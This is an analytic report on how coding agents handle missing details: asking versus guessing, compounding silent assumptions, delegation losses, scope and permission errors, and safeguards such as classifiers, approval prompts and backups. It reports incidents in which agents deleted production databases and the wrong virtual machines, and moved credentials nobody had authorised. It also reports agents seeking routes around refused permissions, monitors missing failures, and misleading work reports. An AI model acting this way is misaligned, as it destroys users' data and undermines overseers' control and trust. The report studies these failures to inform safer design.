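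Planning may also change how often an agent asks. On TheAgentCompany's tasks, Pu and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in its usual setup with a version that wrote an explicit plan and then carried it out. The planning version asked questions in 80% of runs, up from 73%, and averaged 2.5 questions in those runs, up from 1.8. When questions were allowed, its pass@3 was slightly lower, at about 37% compared with 40%.

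The planning version's extra questions were poorly targeted. It asked in 88% of runs on benign variants but in only 77% on outcome-critical ones, whereas the usual setup asked more often when the detail mattered. Pu and colleagues suggest that explicit planning reveals more uncertainty, which seems right, but much of that uncertainty was evidently about things that didn't matter. No user approved the plans in this experiment, so it provides little evidence of how many mistakes an approval step would catch.

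### Going ahead and listing the assumptions

An agent that lists its assumptions at the end doesn't keep anyone waiting, and the list reduces L if the user corrects a mistake before anything depends on it.

Take the deactivated customers again. Suppose reading the list costs one minute, and a user who spots the mistake loses ten minutes instead of 120. If the user spots it with probability r, the expected loss is

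1 + 0.2 × [10r + 120(1 − r)]

With r = 0.7, listing the assumption loses 9.6 minutes on average, compared with 24 for guessing silently and 7.4 for asking, including the five minutes for the question. Listing the assumption therefore gets most of the benefit of asking. It becomes better than asking when r exceeds 0.8, or at a lower r if a question would leave the agent idle overnight.

Listing assumptions helps only if the user catches the wrong ones, which is less likely when the list is long or vague. A user might catch one wrong assumption among three but miss it among forty. Fang and colleagues' plugin made Claude Code explain far more of its decisions, but they counted explanations, not mistakes that developers went on to correct. A list also comes too late when a wrong choice does damage as soon as the agent acts on it.

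### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about asking

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A missing detail is a common example. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. An agent that follows it should need to ask fewer questions.

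*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the Spec's preferred approach to requests that remain ambiguous as covering several readings where possible. In the customer export, the agent could include everyone and add a column showing whether each account is active. The user can then filter the file either way without having to answer a question. This wouldn't help if a program emails every customer in the file.

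The model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, or who might want to take a new opportunity. In other cases, it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A prediction of what a user would decide is not the user's decision, which is a reason to report even a confident guess. An agent could do this without asking anything.

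The phrase "as needed" leaves the agent to judge when a question is worth the interruption. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 is more concrete and lists situations in which a coding agent should stop. Neither the guide nor the Spec guarantees that agents will behave this way. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

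## What silent assumptions do over a long run

A wrong guess does more harm as more work comes to depend on it. Suppose the agent leaves deactivated customers out of the export without saying so. It also writes a passing test that creates one active and one deactivated customer and checks that only the active one appears in the file. A week later, the user asks for a monthly report, and the agent reuses the export's query because it already exists and has a test. Then the user asks for a chart of customers lost per year. The chart uses the same query, which drops everyone who has left, so it shows almost no losses.

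By now, the problem shows up two features away from its cause. The test also makes the assumption harder to correct, because if another agent fixes the query, the test fails and the fix looks like the mistake.

In *The model won't question your premise*, Leth (2026) describes using Claude Code on a food-journal app that tries to identify which food is causing a user's symptoms. To test the app, Leth ran it on generated diaries of imaginary people, each with one food planted as the cause, and measured how often it found that food and how often it wrongly identified a harmless one. Leth ran six rounds of this test, changing one thing in each.

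In every round, the planted food made the person ill about half the times they ate it. The model had picked that rate without noting it down, and later sessions kept it because it was in the code. But someone who falls ill every other time would probably identify the food without an app, and the intended users have milder reactions. When Leth lowered the rate, the earlier results no longer held, and the app, which had looked dependable, looked close to useless.

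This is one developer's account, and Leth can only guess why the model chose 50%. Still, Leth was reading the results after each round. The method was sound for the imaginary person it described, so Leth could not tell from the numbers that this was the wrong person.

An agent's own tests have the same weakness. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents develop features in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code and its passing tests covered every stated criterion, but the code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures. Missing details should be even harder to catch this way, because the agent has no written criterion to test against.

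### The chance that every guess is right

Underspecified tasks often lack several details, and those in HiL-Bench have about four blockers each. If an agent guesses each of k details correctly with probability p, and the guesses are independent, then

P(all correct) = pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of four independent details right, its chance of getting the whole task right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

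But guesses are often not independent. If the agent works out that the customer export is for a mailing list, it will probably leave out both deactivated customers and people who have unsubscribed. If the first of four guesses is right 80% of the time, and each later one is right 95% of the time when the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.95³, or 69%. In general, if each of four guesses is right 80% of the time, the chance that all four are right ranges from 20%, if the errors never coincide, to 80%, if they always do.

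LHAW offers a rough check, because Pu and colleagues removed one detail from some MCP-Atlas tasks and two from others. The table gives pass@3 when the agent asked no questions. If the agent's guesses were independent, one might expect the pass rate with two details missing to be the square of the rate with one missing.

| Model | One detail removed | Two details removed | Square of the one-detail rate |
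|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 43.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 38.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 35.5% | 20.0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 comes close to the square. The two columns describe different tasks, though, so they don't show that Opus 4.5's guesses are independent and the other models' guesses are not. Pu and colleagues count 162 removed details across 100 variants, each from a different original task, which implies that 38 variants had one detail removed and 62 had two. The details in the first group may have been harder to guess than those in the second.

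Half of the 100 variants are outcome-critical, and each group's pass rate depends heavily on how many of these it contains. If both groups had the same mix of variants, their pass rates would be similar regardless of how the guesses were related.

Squaring the pass@3 for one missing detail correctly predicts the pass@3 for two independent details only if the agent makes the same guesses on every attempt. Suppose instead that Opus guesses afresh each time and has a 26.6% chance of getting any one detail right. With one detail missing, its pass@3 is 1 − (1 − 0.266)³, or 60.5%. With two independent details missing, its chance on each attempt is 0.266², or 7.1%, and its pass@3 is only 20%. So even Opus's 38.7% could be well above what independence implies.

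The groups are also small. With 38 variants, Gemini 3 Pro's true one-detail rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%, and squaring those figures gives about 12% and 44%.

The results support the weaker claim that two missing details hurt more than one. All five models scored lower with two details missing than with one. When they could ask questions, four of the five scored higher on the two-detail variants, so the two-detail tasks were probably not harder in themselves. A proper test of independence would remove each detail separately from the same task, then both together, and compare success on single attempts.

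### Requests built on unnoticed mistakes

Small error rates also add up when an agent handles one request after another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request starts a new conversation but keeps the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests check the work after each request, but the agent never learns the results.

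Across ten models, agents completed 51% of the chains on average, meaning the final code passed every hidden test. In 39% of attempts, the agent got every request right the first time and never broke anything that had worked. At each point in the chain, agents failed about 3% to 6% of requests because of new mistakes. At a 5% failure rate, the formula above gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so compounding explains the 39% figure fairly well.

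Agents failed requests about twice as often when the existing code contained an unnoticed mistake. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when no earlier request had failed, 92% after one failure, 86% after two and 61% after three or more. Projects with many failures may be harder, which could explain some of this decline. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests starting from the developers' own code, failures were 9 to 19 percentage points less common than on the broken code. Agents did nearly as well starting from agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as from human-written code.

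The requests in these chains were not deliberately underspecified. Three families of models had to accept each specification as a fair match for its hidden tests, so many of the failures were presumably ordinary errors. A silent assumption should spread the same way, though perhaps at a different rate, because each new request builds on the existing code.

### Early errors and late symptoms

A wrong assumption can also spoil a single run long before any sign of trouble. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses. Human annotators, working from drafts by Claude Opus 4.6, marked the error that decided each outcome. In the median run, this error came at step 7 and the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an unverified assumption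 about the task or its environment.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's repository, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake surfaced 21 steps later, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Those step numbers are approximate because it is difficult to tell in hindsight which step caused a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this by restarting failed runs from many intermediate points and counting how often the agent succeeded from each. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that search and in none of 32 from just after it.

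When four AI judges read the records of these runs, only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. That chance had not fallen at all at about two thirds of the steps they blamed. A human annotator also often missed the largest drop.

The restarts still support the idea that failures begin early. In 35 of 47 failed runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while it was reading. But in 30 of the 47, no single step accounted for half of the total drop. Both agents in the study used fairly small open-weight models, so stronger models may fail differently.

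Many of these false premises were about facts the agent could have checked. A wrong folder eventually causes an error, but a wrong choice about deactivated customers may never cause one. This difference matters because agents often recover when something alerts them. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

### Correcting an assumption late

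Users often supply missing requirements after coding has begun. *The 2× Rework Tax* (Jiang, Cheng et al., 2026) examines this in 3,553 real sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers replayed the file changes and counted how many agent-written lines disappeared in the five edits after a new requirement. They compared this with similar points in the same sessions where the user had not added a requirement.

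On average, agents deleted or replaced 57.5 lines after a late requirement, nearly twice the 29.4 at the comparison points. About 74% of the lost lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so agents had treated much of this code as settled. Only 10.7% of the late requirements contradicted something the user had already said. In most cases, then, agents had followed their instructions, but the user wanted something more specific or something extra.

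The ratio is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.31 to 2.82. A stricter choice of comparison points lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just includes 1, meaning no difference. The count of deleted lines is an upper bound, because reformatting or renaming a file can be counted as deletion.

Jiang and colleagues then tested two agents on 25 tasks. They gave each agent a constraint either at the start or in a second round, after it had written some code. Agents that learned the constraint late changed 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for agents that had known it from the start. But final test correctness was 92.9% with late disclosure and 95.0% with early disclosure. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, even changed fewer lines in total when the constraint came late.

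So a late correction wastes work but doesn't necessarily ruin the result. At least in coding, this weakens the idea that a wrong assumption soon becomes impossible to undo. It fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that a constraint supplied late still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, although a goal supplied late lost most of its value on MCP-Atlas. But the experiment covered only two rounds and involved 9.3 changed lines, compared with 57.5 in real sessions, so it provides little evidence about assumptions that several features have come to rely on.

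Over a longer sequence of changes, agents can also break behaviour that already worked. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly supplied behaviour on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check. An agent that corrects the customer query could similarly break the monthly report.

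Starting again sometimes works better than repairing the work. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 failed runs, using only the steps left in the original budget. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends combining the settled decisions and open questions into one specification before restarting, so that the new run gets the corrected value without the reasoning that led to the wrong one.

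### Someone has to notice

In the late-constraint experiment, the researchers always supplied the correction, but when an agent makes a silent assumption, someone must first discover that a correction is needed. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), developers who hand off a task often return to a report and use it to decide what to review, so they may never review an assumption that the report leaves out.

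Even a brief correction can help. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 60% of the failing tests after such a message, compared with 30% without one. But the repairs led to more chains in which a previously passing test broke. The message also depended on hidden tests that already contained the right answer, and a user who has overlooked a detail doesn't have such tests.

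Another model can't reliably check the work in the user's place. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor runs in progress. It caught 15% of failures caused by false premises when given only the task's name, and 32% when given the task's main requirements. A monitor that reads the same incomplete description as the agent can't check the work against a requirement the description leaves out.

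A user may also notice a symptom and correct the wrong thing. If the chart of lost customers looks empty, the user might ask the agent to fix the chart, and the agent could add a special query for it while leaving the original assumption in the export and the monthly report. Leth suggests that if fixes keep turning up new versions of the same failure, the premise is probably wrong. In Leth's own project, measuring whether a suspected problem existed showed that weeks of work to compensate for it were unnecessary, and that work was removed. The weeks were lost, but leaving the code in the product could have done more harm.

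### Details lost in delegation

Many coding agents now hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally delegate more when a long task is harder. Delegation is another way to lose details, because the agent writing the code may lack information that the lead agent has. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits the lead agent's full context.

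*AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives an example from a test in which agents build other AI agents. A lead agent described the task and some context to a coding subagent in free text. The subagent's program was supposed to read a contract from a field called "file_data", but the lead agent left out that name. The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64" instead, so the finished program never received the contract.

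The benchmark separates these handoff losses from cases where the lead agent never obtained the detail and cases where the subagent had it but still made an error. Asking the user could help when the lead agent lacks the detail. In the contract example, the subagent needed to ask the lead agent, which already had the answer.

A handoff can also pass on a fact without making clear how much it matters. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated office tasks in which one agent correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security review, and another agent received only a summary, plan or note. Some of these handoffs mentioned the review but described it as a formality, and the receiving agent went ahead.

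When Sun and colleagues passed information through several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs weakened or lost the condition. They separately replayed 64 weakened handoffs with the full description of the condition restored, including who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. The receiving agents recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and took the forbidden action in none, down from 85.2%. Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the condition and told the receiving agents to treat the handoffs as authoritative, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary coding projects.

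They did not test the opposite change, in which a guess becomes a requirement, but it seems just as easy to make. A lead agent might reason that dates should "probably" be in UTC, then tell a subagent to "use UTC". The subagent would have no reason to question the instruction and could truthfully report that it had followed the specification. The 50% illness rate gained authority in a similar way when later sessions found it in the code.

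The handbook recommends that every brief to a subagent specify the success criteria and when to stop and report uncertainty. The brief for the customer export could include the line "Use UTC; the user has not confirmed this." The subagent can still proceed, and the lead agent can include the assumption in its final report.

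## When the missing detail is permission or scope

Some missing details concern what the agent is allowed to change rather than what it should build. In the customer export, the user didn't say whether the agent could overwrite existing files. Suppose it saves the new file under the same name as last week's. The new file has the right rows and dates, and every test passes because the tests cover only that file. But last week's file is permanently lost, along with a colleague's manual corrections.

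The colleague didn't write the request and may not discover the loss for days. The user may not have known about the corrections either.

Tests of the finished work often miss this kind of harm. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents frequently crossed boundaries in the code, files and system while appearing to complete their tasks. For example, when asked to delete an irrelevant file, agents removed the wrong one without checking which files the rest of the code imports.

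A request that leaves out scope can sound ordinary. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run". The user probably wants the agent to remove leftovers from the last run, but the agent could take it as an instruction to empty the directory.

Exploring the project also helps less here than with other missing details. An agent can find out what it is able to change, but a working password isn't evidence that the user meant the agent to use it.

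### Incidents in which agents guessed

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one internal incident OpenAI describes, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, and the user apparently hadn't said what to do in that case. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

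In another incident, a user asked the agent to keep a pipeline running but didn't say whether it could use other credentials. When a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, the agent searched hidden caches on the local machine, copied access tokens to the machine running the job and restarted the job. OpenAI doesn't report any lost data, but nobody had authorised the agent to use the credentials it moved.

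OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. If the user forgets to mention a restriction, an agent that works this way assumes it may do what the restriction would have ruled out.

The PocketOS data loss is a mixed case. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when its credentials didn't match. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting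 a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held both the production database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) treats this as a case of missing scope, because the user meant the work to stay in staging but the instruction didn't enforce that. The agent apparently assumed that deleting the volume was within its task. But Chandler also reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked. The unstated scope may explain why the agent picked the wrong thing to delete, but not why it deleted anything without asking.

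In the best-known incident of this kind, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze in July 2025, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, said the agent had instructions not to change any code without permission. Asking about missing details wouldn't have prevented this failure, because Lemkin had already given the agent the relevant instruction.

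### Testing agents on vague operations requests

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a repository or rolling back a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, for 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how exactly they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same across all versions of a task.

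The agents ran without confirmation prompts, and a script compared the environment before and after each run. A run is a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. The table covers runs where the agent acted, pooled over five combinations of model and harness. A run can count in both of the last two columns.

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
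|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated most clearly | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Vague targets caused the most damage. When a phrase like "the old one" fit several candidates, agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. Giving the exact name helped a great deal, but agents still exceeded their scope in almost a third of those runs.

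The last two rows are more worrying because agents acted almost as often when mistakes wouldn't stay contained (64.0% of runs) as when they would (65.5%). By the cost-benefit rule for asking, a larger possible loss should make an agent more willing to stop. These results may understate agents' caution in practice, because only the wording of the request changed, and an agent on a real production system would see other signs of danger.

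Ji and colleagues' main finding is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The ranking also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-v4 had the lowest rate among runs in which it acted but the highest over all runs, because it acted in 83% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 45% in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 11% in OpenCode. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but a more dangerous setting made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("Which branch?"), whereas danger doesn't indicate which fact is missing.

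### Removing the statement of scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested unstated limits more directly. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last, .env.old, is the only copy of the company's production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. It still passed the check for task completion because the junk was gone.

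One experiment used 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one includes a block stating what the user consents to. Without that block, the share of Claude Code runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The experiment resembles the deletion experiments on ordinary requirements, except that the agent didn't need the deleted text to complete the task.

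The size of the effect is uncertain. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, where Qu and colleagues also varied the files and the style of the request, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. They regard the 17.1-point difference as an upper bound that applies to particularly sensitive cases.

The harness made a bigger difference in the larger set. The table gives the share of runs with an out-of-scope action and the share of tasks completed for three models.

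| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the way it asks before continuing. That fits the results, but the harnesses differ in other ways too, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its low rates don't seem to have come from getting less done. Overall, the rates may be somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

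### What the laboratories report

OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting the user's own changes and data, a problem similar to the overwrite question in the export. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna 0.81 and 0.73. When the test also required a correct result, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored only 0.44. With earlier models, OpenAI relied on extra-cautious prompts to prevent overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without them.

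Sol also took more actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is partly responsible, and found that prompts emphasising persistence can make the problem worse. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) likewise found that harness instructions to persist can override an agent's decision to stop. Telling an agent to keep going may therefore discourage it from stopping or seeking approval, as well as from asking clarifying questions.

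In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks with an authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Because the authorised target was a stated limit, this test also doesn't show what Astra does when the user hasn't set one.

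In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had read routine instructions as permission for actions nobody intended. Missing information isn't always the cause of such behaviour. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive.

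### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can't delete a production database if its credentials work only in staging. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent at PocketOS act across environments. Narrow permissions would have contained the mistake even though nobody had specified the scope.

*Permission Denied* (2026) found, however, that every combination of model and harness it tested did worse as security policies tightened. Some completed fewer tasks, some used more tokens and some did both. When refused permission, some agents retried, some gave up and some looked for another route. Looking for another route is risky if it means using someone else's cached credentials.

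Permissions also can't settle every question of scope. The export agent needs write access to the export folder, and that access also lets it destroy last week's file.

A written list of limits is easier to set up, but agents can ignore it, and it can interfere with their work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), adding a rules file cut Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. The rates for three other agents moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every test with a neutral file, so the drop apparently came from the rules themselves rather than from having an extra file.

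### Confirmation that people actually read

A harness can instead ask the user to approve each risky command. The usual objection is that people stop paying attention when they see too many prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless.

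In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

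Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the block rate by less than one percentage point. Willison, a software developer, agrees that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands still got through.

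Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

These checks work best on commands that look dangerous, but a command based on a wrong guess about scope may look harmless. The user asked the agent to write a file to the export folder, so a classifier can recognise the problem only if its input shows that someone has edited the old file. Anthropic now gives its classifier the repository's status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. A harness could give it similar information about the export by checking whether the file has changed since the nightly job wrote it.

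The wording of the permission prompt probably matters too. "Someone has edited last week's file since it was created. Replace it?" gives the user a reason to refuse that "Allow write to customers.csv?" leaves out. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they look more carefully when there is a real decision to make, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

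Ji and colleagues recommend requiring human approval only for high-stakes systems and letting agents work freely where mistakes stay contained. Despite its results, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production.

### Making mistakes reversible

Backups help even when neither the agent nor the user notices the gap in time, but only if the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data, so a single call deleted both, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

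Users also need to know what they can restore, and the agent may be wrong about this. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

For the customer export, copying last week's file before replacing it takes seconds and makes a wrong guess about overwriting almost harmless.

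Backups can't reverse a disclosure. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

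## How far the test results apply to real coding sessions

Benchmark tasks have a correct result set in advance, and researchers make them underspecified by removing part of the description. Users in a real session type what comes to mind, may not have decided the rest, and react to the work as it appears. Because of these differences, some test results understate how well agents do in ordinary use, and others overstate it.

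### Artificial gaps and natural ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared Ambig-SWE's shortened issues with SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The natural issues had more code snippets, error messages, references to files and lines, steps for reproducing the bug, external links and unfinished sentences. They found no trait that was more common in the shortened issues. GPT-4o evidently removed more detail when it shortened the issues than real users tend to leave out, although some natural issues are just as vague.

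Ambig-SWE's vague issues lack error messages, so agents have less to work from, and missing details probably reduce their success more than in a typical vague bug report. But agents should also notice the gaps more easily, because a real report with a long error trace can look thorough even if it never mentions the correct behaviour.

Requests to coding agents also differ from bug reports. In *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, developers rarely specified tasks at the start but refined them turn by turn. Some of their opening messages may well contain less detail than Ambig-SWE's summaries, but developers can add the missing details in the next message.

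### Users who already know the answer

A simulated user normally has fixed requirements and replies as soon as the agent asks a question. Newer tests vary the user's behaviour but still set the answers in advance. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) models its simulated users on behaviour in real sessions, but gives them the complete specification and a reference solution. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) adds requirements during the work, but its developers wrote them beforehand.

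The tests give users a fixed goal, which is fairly realistic. In *SWE-chat*, the most common type of user keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. Users changed their overall goal in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. The tests mainly leave out users who don't yet know the answer to the agent's question, so they probably overstate how useful questions are in practice.

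Many tests also require the agent to ask, or at least tell it that someone is available to answer questions. Records of ordinary use are better evidence of how often agents ask without such prompting.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude rated the complexity of each task, and the researchers compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification and how often users interrupted it.

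Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic's summary of the study.

Many of these stops had little to do with missing details. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, only 13% of Claude Code's reasons for stopping were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, which can also settle a missing detail. Claude Code also stopped to get test results, credentials or approval. If these shares held for the most complex tasks, Claude Code would have asked about something the user left open in roughly 2% to 8% of turns.

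The study can't show whether these were the right questions, because nobody counted how many requests had an important gap. Asking a question in 8% of turns could be enough or far too little, depending on how many turns needed one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions.

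*SWE-chat*'s results are less favourable. The September 2026 version reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers call the low rate of questions surprising given Anthropic's results. The two sets of users differ, since *SWE-chat* covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. The counting methods may also differ, because the paper's example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, so its count may leave out questions asked in ordinary messages.

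These rates are per turn, but most benchmarks report the share of runs that include a question. A typical Claude Code session in published logs has five user messages. If the agent had an independent 3% chance of asking after each message, it would ask at least once in about 14% of these sessions. That is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 11% on LHAW's coding tasks and far below GPT-5.2's 81%. The comparison is loose because many real requests are complete, and sometimes the user only wants code explained. Claude Code asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8% of turns) than when they wanted an explanation or tests (2.7%).

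### Corrections over details the user never gave

Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back on the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts. This figure includes reports of bugs, rejected work and changes of mind, so it doesn't measure how often agents guess wrong about missing details.

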